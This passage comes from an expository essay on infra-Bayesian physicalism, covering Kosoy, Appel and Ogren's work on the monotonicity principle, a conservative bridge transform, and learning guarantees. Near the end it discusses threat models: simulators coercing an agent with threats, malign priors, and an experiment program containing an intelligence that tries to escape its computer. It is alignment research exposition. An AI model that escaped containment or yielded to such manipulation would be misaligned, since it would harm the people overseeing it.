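Kosoy and Appel suggest that the practical harm might be limited. The agent would choose wrongly if its only options were total destruction and something worse, but they think something would already have gone badly wrong by that point. The agent might also create several disconnected worlds, some of them terrible. In their example, an AI tries to satisfy two users, Alice and Bob, by making a separate world for each. Alice's world might contain atrocities against Bob, and the AI would not treat them as bad. Kosoy and Appel say that this question needs more careful analysis and that they may have missed some dangers.

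They considered four responses to the conflict with human preferences. The one they found most plausible is that humans are not perfect physicalists, so we need a different theory to describe what we want. The second is that the formalism might be wrong. The third is that nobody can be certain that death ends all experience, so a person who seems to prefer death to suffering might be giving some weight to an afterlife. The last is to accept the principle and its strange consequences.

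About a year after publishing the theory, Kosoy wrote that the conflict was still the strongest objection to it. She had made little progress on the theory's open problems, and every solution she knew required accepting a strange philosophical conclusion.

### A version without the principle

Kosoy's research notes sketch a modification that removes the monotonicity principle. Marcus Ogren (2025) sets it out with proofs in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. A hypothesis is now a set $\Theta$ of contributions over pairs $(y,\alpha)$, so it directly describes the programs' outputs and the possibilities that physics leaves open. It has to meet two conditions:

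1. The actual outputs $y$ must be among the possibilities in $\alpha$.
2. For every contribution $\theta$ in $\Theta$ and every function $s:\Gamma\to\Gamma$, $\Theta$ must also contain the contribution

$$\theta_s(y',\alpha)=\begin{cases}\displaystyle\sum_{y:\,s(y)=y'}\theta(y,\alpha)&\text{if }y'\in\alpha,\\[4pt]0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The second condition prevents a hypothesis from specifying the result of a calculation that the universe never runs. If physics leaves three possible assignments of outputs open, a hypothesis that allows one of them must allow all three. If physics rules out two of them, the hypothesis can allow only the third. In Ogren's example, a hypothesis can't give 63 as the only possible answer to 7 times 9 unless something in the universe depends on the answer, such as a calculator or 63 objects arranged in a rectangle.

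Ogren defines a "conservative" bridge transform to get such hypotheses from descriptions of physics. It keeps only those results of the original transform in which physics determines as little as possible, then adds whatever the second condition requires, along with mixtures, limits and smaller contributions. Kosoy describes this as assuming that a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must.

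The two transforms differ on the earlier example in which the only physical bit is always 0. The original transform allows the program to be running or not, while the conservative one implies that it isn't running. An agent using the conservative transform can therefore expect a loss of 0.5 if it switches off the painful simulation and 0.9 if it doesn't, so it presses the button.

Such an agent can also avoid causing suffering through its own planning. Ogren points out that an agent can learn something about a person's likely reaction without simulating that person in full. If the full simulation would be bad, the agent can use a rough estimate instead. Under the monotonicity principle, it would have no such reason to avoid the full simulation.

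Ogren proves that the conservative transform always produces a valid hypothesis. The transform leaves valid hypotheses unchanged, so it can produce all of them. According to Kosoy's notes, mixtures of valid hypotheses are also valid, and the method can still translate physical theories such as her version of quantum mechanics.

But the conservative transform loses an important property of the original. Suppose a rough description of the world contains only a bit that is always 0, and a closer look reveals another bit that copies the program's output. With the original transform, the agent would go from thinking that the program might be running to being sure that it is, whereas with the conservative transform it would start out sure that the program isn't running and then become sure that it is.

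Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change in their first paper and expected it to make learning harder for this reason. An agent could keep both descriptions as separate hypotheses and shift weight between them as evidence arrives. But Kosoy thinks an agent can learn that a program is running and can never confidently learn that it isn't, which limits any guarantee about learning.

Dropping the principle might also let simulators influence the agent with threats. Threatening to create suffering doesn't work on a monotonic agent, because extra computations never increase its loss. Simulators can only offer to run something it values, or refuse to. An agent that counts suffering as bad would have a reason to take the threat seriously. This is an inference from the two definitions. How the agent should respond to threats is a separate problem.

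Ogren relates simulation hypotheses to cases like the towel over the camera, where physicalism makes the false hypothesis much more complicated. This argument is weaker against simulators, because their universe can have simple laws with no exceptions, and its inhabitants decide when the simulation stops matching our world.

### Learning when some mistakes are permanent

Infra-Bayesian physicalism has no counterpart to Cohen and colleagues' theorem that BoMAI will probably come to plan only with benign models. Proving one would require a definition of "benign" for hypotheses without an observation stream and a prior under which malign hypotheses have limited weight.

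They would also need an algorithm that a real computer could run. Checking the definition of the bridge transform directly soon becomes impossible as the number of programs grows. With three programs that each output one bit, there are 8 possible assignments of outputs and $8^8$ functions to check, or about 16.8 million. With ten programs, the number of functions has more than 3,000 digits. A better method might avoid most of this work, but Kosoy and Appel leave open how hard the transform is to compute.

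Kosoy told Filan that the amount of computation planning requires depends on the prior, as it does for ordinary learners. Even a universal prior with limited resources makes planning require an extreme amount of computation. Planning can be fast if the agent considers only a small class of simple environments, and she had early results suggesting that this is sometimes true for infra-Bayesian agents too. But a class that small would probably exclude both our physics and the simulators, so we would learn little from it about which of them would win.

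Guarantees about learning face a more basic problem. Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons, one of which will destroy it, and it has no way to find out beforehand which one. No learning method can reliably avoid the mistake. Researchers call this a trap. When Kosoy discussed possible guarantees with Filan, she assumed that some easy and safe experiment could tell the agent which kind of universe it is in. No such experiment exists if a simulation matches our world perfectly until the attack.

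In her later notes, Kosoy therefore concentrates on learning mathematics, where an agent with enough computing power can test its beliefs without risking a permanent mistake. She describes an agent with three parts. A computer runs experiments, such as rough simulations of possible plans. A learning algorithm chooses the experiments and uses the results to write a program. After the learning algorithm has finished, a controller runs that program and interacts with the outside world.

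Let $\tau$ be the amount of computing time the agent spends on learning. Leaving out some technical corrections, Kosoy's condition for successful learning is

$$\sum_{\tau<N}\ell_\tau(\mu)\;\le\;\sum_{\tau<N}\left(\min_\pi\ell_\tau(\pi)+p_\tau\,\varepsilon_N\right),\qquad \varepsilon_N\to0.$$

Here $\ell_\tau(\mu)$ is the expected loss of an agent that learns by method $\mu$ for time $\tau$, and the minimum is the loss it would have had with the best possible choices over that time. $p_\tau$ is the largest probability, according to the agent's hypothesis, that the universe contains a copy of the agent that has followed $\mu$ so far. The condition requires the average difference between the agent's loss and the best possible loss to shrink towards zero as $N$ grows.

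The learning algorithm has to choose some of its experiments at random. If it tested a plan on a fixed list of cases, the worst-case hypothesis could be that the plan works on exactly those cases and fails on all others.

The condition also ignores side effects of the experiments. Kosoy recognises that this could be dangerous, because a program the agent runs as an experiment might contain an intelligence that tries to break out of the computer. She thinks this is unlikely, because nothing inside the experiments can observe the outside world during the learning phase. However, the beings in the malign-prior argument cannot see our world either, and they learn about it by working out what other universes might contain.

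Kosoy's condition defines successful learning, but she does not give an algorithm that satisfies it. Such an algorithm would learn the consequences of the agent's beliefs about the physical universe without correcting those beliefs, because the condition treats the physical prior as fixed. If that prior gave simulators most of the weight, the agent would become better at planning for a world that simulators control.
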